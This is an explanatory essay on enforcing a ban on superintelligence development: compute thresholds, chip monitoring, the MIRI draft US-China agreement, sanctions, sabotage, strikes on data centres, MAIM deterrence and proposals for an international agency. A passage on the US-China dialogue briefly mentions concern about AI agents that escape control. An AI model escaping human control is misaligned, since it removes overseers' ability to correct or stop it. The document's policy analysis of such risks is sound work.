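# Who would enforce a ban on advanced AI development, and could the enforcer be independent?

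## What a ban would forbid and what enforcing it involves

A ban on advanced AI development is a law or treaty that forbids developing AI systems above a stated level. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban intended to be temporary. Most current proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters fear that nobody could control such a system, and they want governments to stop development before anyone builds one.

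A ban needs an enforcer, meaning a body that monitors compliance, rules on violations or imposes penalties. The candidates include a national regulator, an international agency, the intelligence services, and the United States and China acting together. The enforcer would need unusual powers, such as the power to enter private data centres, question researchers and act against projects in other countries. People who want a ban can therefore still disagree about who should hold those powers and whether the enforcer could stay free of pressure from governments, AI companies and spies.

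### What the proposals would forbid

The simplest line to draw is a limit on computation. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised processors, which gradually adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. Engineers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a compute threshold is the total above which a rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. This ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which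 by the paper's estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Both models fall below the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before the US Congress, which would pause development from 10²⁵ operations upwards, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

An enforcer can apply a compute threshold before training starts, without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. But the computation needed to reach a given capability falls every year, by a factor of three according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and their draft requires no monitoring below that level. Someone would have to keep lowering the thresholds or slow the research that makes them obsolete.

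That is why Scher and colleagues also want to prohibit some research, chiefly work on better training algorithms and work that would undermine the monitoring. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and want the restriction to be narrow. It would still be the hardest part of their plan to police, since an algorithm leaves far less physical trace than a data centre. They think policing would be somewhat easier because few people have the relevant skills, thousands or tens of thousands by their estimate. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

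Other drafters define the forbidden AI by what it can do. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The Standard reports that the House bill describes it as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A system that only equalled people would meet the summary's definition but might not meet the bill's. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities at once becomes unacceptable. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so an enforcer that relied on capability tests alone might discover the violation only after the system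 existed. A compute threshold is a cruder test but applies earlier, and a drafter can use both.

### Why enforcement plans start from chips

Software is hard to police because anyone can copy it at almost no cost, send it across a border or alter it in seconds. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, argues that hardware has none of these properties. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, he compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

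Developers train and run AI models on specialised processors called AI chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, the dominant designer, relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce its chips, and TSMC's most advanced production depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Inspectors who could track chips from a handful of factories would know where most new computing power was going, but they would still have to find the chips that companies and governments had already bought. Scher and colleagues think this search is unavoidable because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and because neither the US nor the Chinese government would believe the other's voluntary declarations.

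The draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out runs that would need approval under the draft, but it could hardly complete a prohibited one.

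Aguirre is optimistic that chips could do much of the checking themselves. They could confirm their own location, connect only to an approved list of other chips, or stop working unless a regulator renews a licence, and he notes that phones already contain comparable security features. Scher and colleagues regard such methods as immature and expect that owners could get round them if inspectors did not know where the chips were. They would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access. Their caution seems right for now, because a phone's security protects its owner against a thief, whereas a chip under a ban would have to resist its own owner, who might be a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

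Chips are also the reason so many of the plans are international. Aguirre argues that a company can usually escape a ban in one country by moving, so he includes prohibited development among the matters governments have to settle with each other. A country can still restrict the computing infrastructure on its own soil. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced in March, targets data centres.

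### The four tasks of enforcement

Enforcement consists of four tasks: setting the rules, monitoring, ruling on violations, and coercion. Different bodies can do these tasks, although public argument tends to assume that one body must do them all. An imaginary case shows how they could be divided.

Suppose a satellite photographs a remote warehouse with new power lines and heavy cooling equipment, and nobody has declared a data centre there. This matters only because a legislature or treaty conference has already set a rule, such as one requiring owners to declare any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Monitoring the site may then involve both an intelligence service that owns the satellite and an electricity regulator that holds records of the building's power use. Neither can see what the machines are doing, so inspectors from a third body ask to go in. A visit made at short notice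 because another party suspects the site is called a challenge inspection.

Suppose inspectors find AI chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s, and the owner says they have only run existing models for paying customers and have never trained a new one. The job of ruling on whether the owner violated the ban could fall to a judge, a regulator's own tribunal or a council of governments, and each would probably ask for different evidence. If the ruling goes against the owner, police can seize the chips if the local government cooperates. If that government is itself behind the project, enforcement depends on pressure from other states. In Scher and colleagues' plan, that pressure begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the project.

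On the same assumptions as before, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. If a court took three months to hear the case, the forbidden model would exist long before the ruling, and its owner could have copied it elsewhere by then. This creates pressure to let the inspectors shut a site down before the case is heard, which gives the same body the power to monitor, judge and coerce. One compromise would be an emergency order that lapses unless a judge confirms it within days, though it would work only where the inspectors could enter the site.

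Existing proposals divide the work differently. Under the MIRI draft, a council led by the United States and China would make decisions, and the two countries' intelligence agencies would help find chips. The congressional bill would put a single new department in charge of making rules, monitoring and ordering shutdowns, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

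### Independent from whom, and in what

Independence means freedom from direction, so a claim that an enforcer is independent needs to specify from whom. Four parties could put pressure on the enforcer of an AI ban. The government of the day might want it to spare a favoured company or harass a hostile one. The member states of an international agency might shield their own laboratories. AI companies have an interest in lenient rules. Security agencies, meaning the intelligence services, the military and the national-security police, might want to use the enforcer's access for espionage or hide military projects from it.

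Each of them can exert influence through appointments, money, staff or information, and a body can be well protected against some of these and exposed to others. For example, an inspectorate is the part of an enforcer that visits sites and collects evidence. Its director might serve a fixed term that no minister can cut short, and its budget might come from a levy that no government can withhold. But if it hears of suspicious warehouses only when one country's intelligence service passes on a tip, that service still largely decides where the inspectors go and can protect a site by not reporting it.

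An enforcer could also depend on companies for staff and information. If only some tens of thousands of people understand frontier AI research, it will have to recruit from the firms it oversees, and some of its staff will hope to go back. Getting independent information may be even harder. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as part of the basis for shared limits on AI. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator that based its limits on such figures would depend on the company for its facts, even if its budget were secure.

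Writers also use "independent" to mean independent of the country being checked. When Scher and colleagues support "independent" verification by the United States and China, they mean that each power checks the other by its own means and need not trust anyone else's findings. This checking still depends entirely on the government doing it and on that government's spies.

Some tasks need more independence than others. Voters may reasonably expect elected politicians to set the threshold and answer for it. The case for independence is much stronger for the people who decide whether a particular company has broken the rule. Coercion ultimately relies on police or armed forces that answer to a state.

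### Where things stand in December 2026

No ban on superintelligence is in force. The House and Senate versions of the congressional bill are in committee, and TechRadar reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, one of its two sponsors, intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. The Standard notes that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

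The United States instead has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed in September 2026. Each company agreed to run technical controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. There is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim for their board committees to have met by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

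The accord leaves the four tasks almost entirely to the companies. They develop the standards together, hire the auditors who do the outside checking, and rely on their own boards to make sure problems get fixed. Nobody can compel them. An auditor may well be honest and competent, but under these terms it depends on its client for money and access.

Calls for stronger measures have grown since the summer. Some are for a ban and others are for a slowdown, which would keep the development of more capable AI legal but delay it or attach conditions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, supports a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build more capable AI first, and he outlines legislation on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development.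 On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits could move as safeguards improve, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do. Both companies have delayed or paused some training this autumn, but according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), they have also continued to release frontier models.

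On the other side, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the congressional ban. At the United Nations in September, speakers mostly called for measures milder than a ban. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control and the Secretary-General asked for "responsible pacing". He also reports that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre himself wanted more, including a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors.

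A slowdown also needs an enforcer, arguably one with more discretion, because someone has to judge, model by model, whether the safeguards are good enough for the next step. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to make that judgement reliably. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams (2026), they warn of "regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before with official approval. Under a flat ban above a compute threshold, the enforcer would not have to make most of those judgements. Someone would still have to decide how far to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and every company near it would have a stake in that decision.

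## The case for enforcement by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China, the two countries most capable of building superintelligence, in charge of preventing it. An earlier draft treaty gave much of this work to a dedicated agency, ISIA, but the MIRI draft of November 2025 leaves most of the checking and all of the coercion to governments.

They start with the United States and China because neither could achieve much alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but restrained nobody else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The plan therefore needs a bargain between the two countries first, and then joint pressure on everyone else.

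### How the MIRI agreement would work

The coalition is governed by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body keeps the registers of chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the rules. The council acts only by consensus, so either country can block its decisions, and either can also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General can change a threshold alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it.

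This technical body would have very little independence from the two powers. They appoint its head for a four-year term, can recall the head early, and supply the body's regular budget. The draft requires the body to pass everything it learns to both governments and expressly forbids it to filter or withhold anything.

The thresholds give the two countries a direct say over other people's research. Before starting any training run in the monitored band, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data for review and use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then each sign before training can start. Both OpenAI and a French laboratory training a fairly modest model would need these signatures. The technical body can exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP,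 where the ban begins.

The limit on further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies, so the lower limit is meant to stop people from substantially improving them.

Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have 120 days to register them and move them to declared sites, where inspectors would continuously monitor their use. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Finding small clusters would take far more surveillance than finding large ones.

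The coalition would rely on national intelligence agencies to find hidden sites. Scher and colleagues think that giving an international body spies good enough to reassure governments would be unprecedented. They also think it is unnecessary, since any government that fears superintelligence already has a reason to look for attempts to build it. Each member would promise not to interfere with the others' satellites or conceal sites from them, a rule borrowed from Cold War missile treaties. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations that once did frontier AI work.

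Whistleblowers matter most where satellites and inspectors cannot reach, such as inside a military base. Members would have to offer asylum and safe passage to people who report violations and to their families. Confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting, and retaliation would violate the agreement. But the council would rule on such violations by consensus, and the draft makes no exception when the accused is a council member. The United States or China could therefore apparently block a finding that it had punished one of its own whistleblowers.

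Challenge inspections have the same weakness. Any member may request one, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. But the council must first agree unanimously, so the United States could block an inspection of a warehouse in Nevada by voting no. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The MIRI draft models the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

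### Why rivals might not need a referee

Neither government is likely to rely on an outside body when its survival could be at risk. If a neutral agency told an American president that China had no secret project, the president would still ask the CIA. Since the two countries will check each other anyway, an agreement that makes the checking easier may achieve more than one that adds an independent enforcer both distrust. Each government also has a stronger motive than an international official to search thoroughly, because its main adversary may overtake it if it misses a hidden data centre.

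The best evidence for this argument comes from arms control between Washington and Moscow. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides inspected each other without a neutral inspectorate. The INF Treaty let inspectors stand at the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The two rivals accepted these inspections because each wanted to see what the other was doing.

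Counting missiles is easier than establishing what a chip is calculating, though. Mutual checking is also good at detecting violations but much less good at settling disputes about them. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, Russia denied it, and no third party had the authority to rule. The United States withdrew in 2019. An independent referee could not have forced Russia to comply, but other governments would have found its finding harder to dismiss than an American accusation.

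The other half of the case is that the United States and China have the power to make reluctant countries comply, while no international agency has an army or controls access to a large market. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two powers could persuade nearly every other state to join, and could suppress dangerous projects in the rest. Members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, but the coalition would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. This looks like a fairly attractive deal for countries without a serious AI programme of their own.

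### Collusion, excluded states and authoritarian risk

Two governments that share control of enforcement could also use it for their own benefit. They could amend the agreement by consensus between themselves, even if other members objected, and approve exemptions for each other's companies. They could also agree not to look too closely at each other's military data centres, where the draft already gives foreign inspectors less access. The Director-General may publish information if that seems necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. This is a real safeguard, but a Director-General who embarrassed both powers could expect to be dismissed quickly.

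A secret joint project seems unlikely, because each country would fear that the other would gain more from it. A gradual loosening of the ban is easier to imagine. Both governments have companies that want to train bigger models, and each could tolerate the other's exemptions in return for its own. Many countries already complain about something similar under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament but still have their arsenals.

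Other states would accept most of the obligations but have very little say. They could request inspections, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites, but that board has 35 members. They say the council could expand, but argue that a smaller one can change the rules faster.

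Leaving other countries out makes the plan faster, but it depends on some of them. Besides the Dutch lithography machines and the Taiwanese factories, it needs South Korea, which makes much of the specialised memory in AI chips. The draft would give China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, a veto over rules for an industry that Taiwan regards as vital to its security. The authors suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear safeguards through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan might well find inspections harder to accept if one of the inspectors represented Beijing.

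The paper concedes that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". It lists centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers as elements that a government could abuse. Each member would also need a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the prohibited ones and to punish those who do prohibited research. In a country without independent courts, such an agency could easily become another way to control scientists.

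They reply that the alternative is worse. They expect that if the race continues and someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with hardly any public oversight and possibly no way to remove them. A ban would allow time to create better institutions. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some research, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls would reduce the danger of abuse.

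This argument is a strong reply to someone who would prefer no ban. It does little to justify this choice of enforcer, because it compares the plan only with an uncontrolled race, not with a ban under broader or more independent supervision. The multilateral controls are also weak, because two governments hold all the votes and one of them is a one-party state.

### From sanctions to air strikes

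Under the draft, a member that suspects another of a violation must notify it, and the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the council then finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members can also freeze assets and refuse visas. Force is supposed to come last, but the draft lets members skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

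Sanctions work best when every large economy applies them, and the UN Security Council can make them compulsory. To pass, they need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or an ally, so an AI project in a country friendly to Russia might escape UN sanctions even if the United States and China agreed on them.

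Diplomats found a way round this problem for Iran. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal and lifted its sanctions, it included a mechanism known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

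Russia and China then declared the step invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. Snapback removed the legal obstacle but did not secure the cooperation of two of the countries whose support mattered most. An AI agreement could use a similar device against smaller states, but it would be much harder to use against the United States or China, since either could veto the resolution that created the device.

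Export controls suit AI particularly well because so few companies make the chips. Scher and colleagues would require the consent of both council members before anyone transferred chip-making equipment, even between members of the coalition. A country cut off from new supplies could keep using its existing chips, but these typically last only a few years.

However, smugglers can evade export controls. The authors estimate that they have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China despite American restrictions. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close another route, Chinese firms' use of American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to five countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth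 at APEC*. The MIRI plan assumes that China would help to close such routes, but China is currently the main target of the controls.

Sanctions and export controls also take months or years to hurt. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s, running in a fast low-precision format, could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under three hours. At the same speed, a run a hundred times larger would take about twelve days. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site of that size and started training, economic pressure would come too late to stop the run, though the threat of it could deter the government from starting.

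Sabotage is faster. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it. A similar attack might disable a data centre's cooling or corrupt a training run. Saboteurs usually prefer to stay anonymous, but the draft would require a member to publish, as soon as security allowed, its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping.

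The last resort is to seize or bomb the hardware. Any member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence could do this without prior approval, as long as the response was necessary and proportionate. The council would review the action afterwards, but condemning it would presumably take consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding that its own air strike was unjustified. The proposal relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, arguing that it can cover pre-emptive action because the threat could develop quickly. Many international lawyers would reject that argument for a project that might be years from success, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it.

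Iran again provides the nearest precedent. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States struck three of them, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. The Security Council had authorised neither attack. The bombing came three months before the UN sanctions returned and while the United States and Iran were still negotiating, so governments do not necessarily exhaust milder measures before using force.

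The Pentagon later estimated that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, accusing its inspectors of serving Iran's enemies. The agency could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

A data centre is an easier target than Fordow, since it usually stands above ground and needs a power supply that is hard to hide. Destroying it during a training run would probably stop the run. An attack after the run had finished might achieve much less, because copies of the model could already be elsewhere.

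Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of such attacks could restrain countries even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with espionage and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities.

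MAIM is attractive because it does not require trust, a council or a vote, but it would not enforce a ban. It is meant to stop one country from getting decisively ahead, and it leaves both sides free to develop more capable AI at roughly the same pace. It also requires each side to recognise a dangerous project in time. A rival can see a new data centre by satellite, but it may not notice an algorithmic breakthrough that makes an existing one ten times more useful. An attack would fail if it came too late, and one based on a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers.

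### Who could coerce the United States or China

No outside body could enforce a ban on the United States or China. Both countries can veto UN sanctions, both have nuclear weapons, and few governments could afford to stop trading with either. Even North Korea, a much weaker country, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite the sanctions that followed.

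That leaves the United States and China to coerce each other, and each can do the other economic harm. The United States can restrict advanced chips, and China can restrict rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic components. After China tightened its rare earth controls in 2025, the two countries agreed to a truce. This suggests that economic pressure between equals leads to a bargain. A ban needs more than a bargain, because a compromise that let each side run a few forbidden projects would defeat its purpose.

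The most credible penalty for cheating is probably that the other side would resume development too. If Washington discovered a secret Chinese project, it could leave the agreement and restart its own work, and Beijing would know this in advance. The threat works as long as both governments believe a race would end badly for them. It would deter a leader much less if they came to believe their country could win safely.

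Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they leave out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. The two powers could also put their largest clusters in third countries, which could seize them if either power left the agreement. These arrangements would give each side some real power to coerce the other without launching a missile. They would also let one government cripple a large part of the other's economy in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, and neither military seems likely to agree to that now.

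The draft requires a country that withdraws to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This is a serious obligation for most members, but nobody could take the chips from the United States or China if either refused to comply. The two-power plan therefore offers a plausible enforcer against almost every country except these two, whose restraint matters most. Their compliance would depend on good detection and on their continuing to want the ban.

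### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about a ban. China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue took place in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping visited the White House, both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

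Washington calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, so the American name does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the American aims include preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

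Even the incident channel will take work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks cooperation is harder because China remains close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

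The November meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen changed little. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims they also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but this is unconfirmed.

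Washington announced new chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as tests of a fragile détente.

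Scher and colleagues expected roughly this starting point and sketch a staged path from talks to a treaty. The incident channel resembles an early step, a secure line between senior officials. At the same stage, each country would also tell the other confidentially where its data centres are and give notice of its largest training runs. Limits on training, and tests of how to verify them, come after that. These later steps go further than a hotline for reporting accidents, because they would require each government to expose its most valuable computing sites to its chief rival.

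The two governments also disagree in public about who should govern AI. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role, Yeni Şafak reports. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government has asked for a two-country council with power over AI in the rest of the world.

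## The case for an independent international agency

The main alternative to joint American and Chinese control is a permanent agency that belongs to all its member states and employs its own inspectors. Supporters usually model it on either the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the ban on chemical weapons. Both bodies depend on governments for money and force. They are independent mainly in that no single government directs their staff.

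### Who has proposed an agency

Andrea Miotti drafted an early treaty text while working at Conjecture, an AI company. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban civilian and military systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms humans in most or all domains.

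Miotti's text commits members to negotiate an agency in good faith but does not create one. Until the agency exists, members report their own large concentrations of chips and settle disputes by talking. This lets the treaty take effect quickly, 60 days after a second country ratifies it. But two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without restraining any major AI developer.

The future agency would both verify the ban and study powerful AI to learn how to control it, and these two jobs could conflict. It could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely, so it would be judging the success of its own research.

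Miotti later founded ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, calls for an international commission to oversee AI development and an independent tribunal to judge violations. ControlAI argues that a national ban cannot protect a country from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

The most detailed design is the International Superintelligence Agency, or ISIA. It comes from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

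The limits are the same as in the later MIRI agreement, but here the agency applies them. Developers would submit runs in the monitored band to ISIA for review. If ISIA did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, though ISIA could extend the deadline repeatedly. It could also order a developer to pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. These regulatory powers go well beyond those of the IAEA, which checks nuclear material but leaves national authorities to license reactors.

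Political leaders have asked for much less. In September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

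Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), count more than 30 leaders who have endorsed creating an international AI agency. This slightly overstates their support, because the signatories agreed only to explore the idea.

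They did not ask for a ban either. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to request even a slowdown. Stubb said he personally favoured a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he left its form open because some governments have reservations about the UN.

Much of the discussion has since moved to sharing information. The Independent Singapore reports that the leaders discussed reporting AI incidents to each other when they met online in October, and that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot scheme. That month, around 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

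In November France led a declaration on early warning of serious incidents, with support from Canada, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic among others. The declaration is voluntary, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist, expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Incident reports would help an enforcer, but it would also need the right to enter a data centre.

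### How an agency works in law

A treaty gives an agency its powers, and only countries that join the treaty have to accept them. Usually, a conference of all members meets about once a year, a smaller council makes most decisions in between, and a Director-General runs the permanent staff. The IAEA's Statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention both forbid the Director-General and staff from taking instructions from any government.

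The IAEA inspects a country under a safeguards agreement, which the country signs separately from joining the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign one. Inspectors then regularly visit the sites the country has declared. If they suspect that it is hiding something elsewhere, the Director-General can request a special inspection and the Board of Governors can demand one. The inspectors cannot force their way in, so a government can still refuse in practice, but the Board may treat the refusal as non-compliance.

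The chemical weapons rules are stricter. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the council has only 12 hours to stop it. The inspected country can protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. Even so, no member had requested one by 2025. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its evidence, and the accused could respond with a request of its own.

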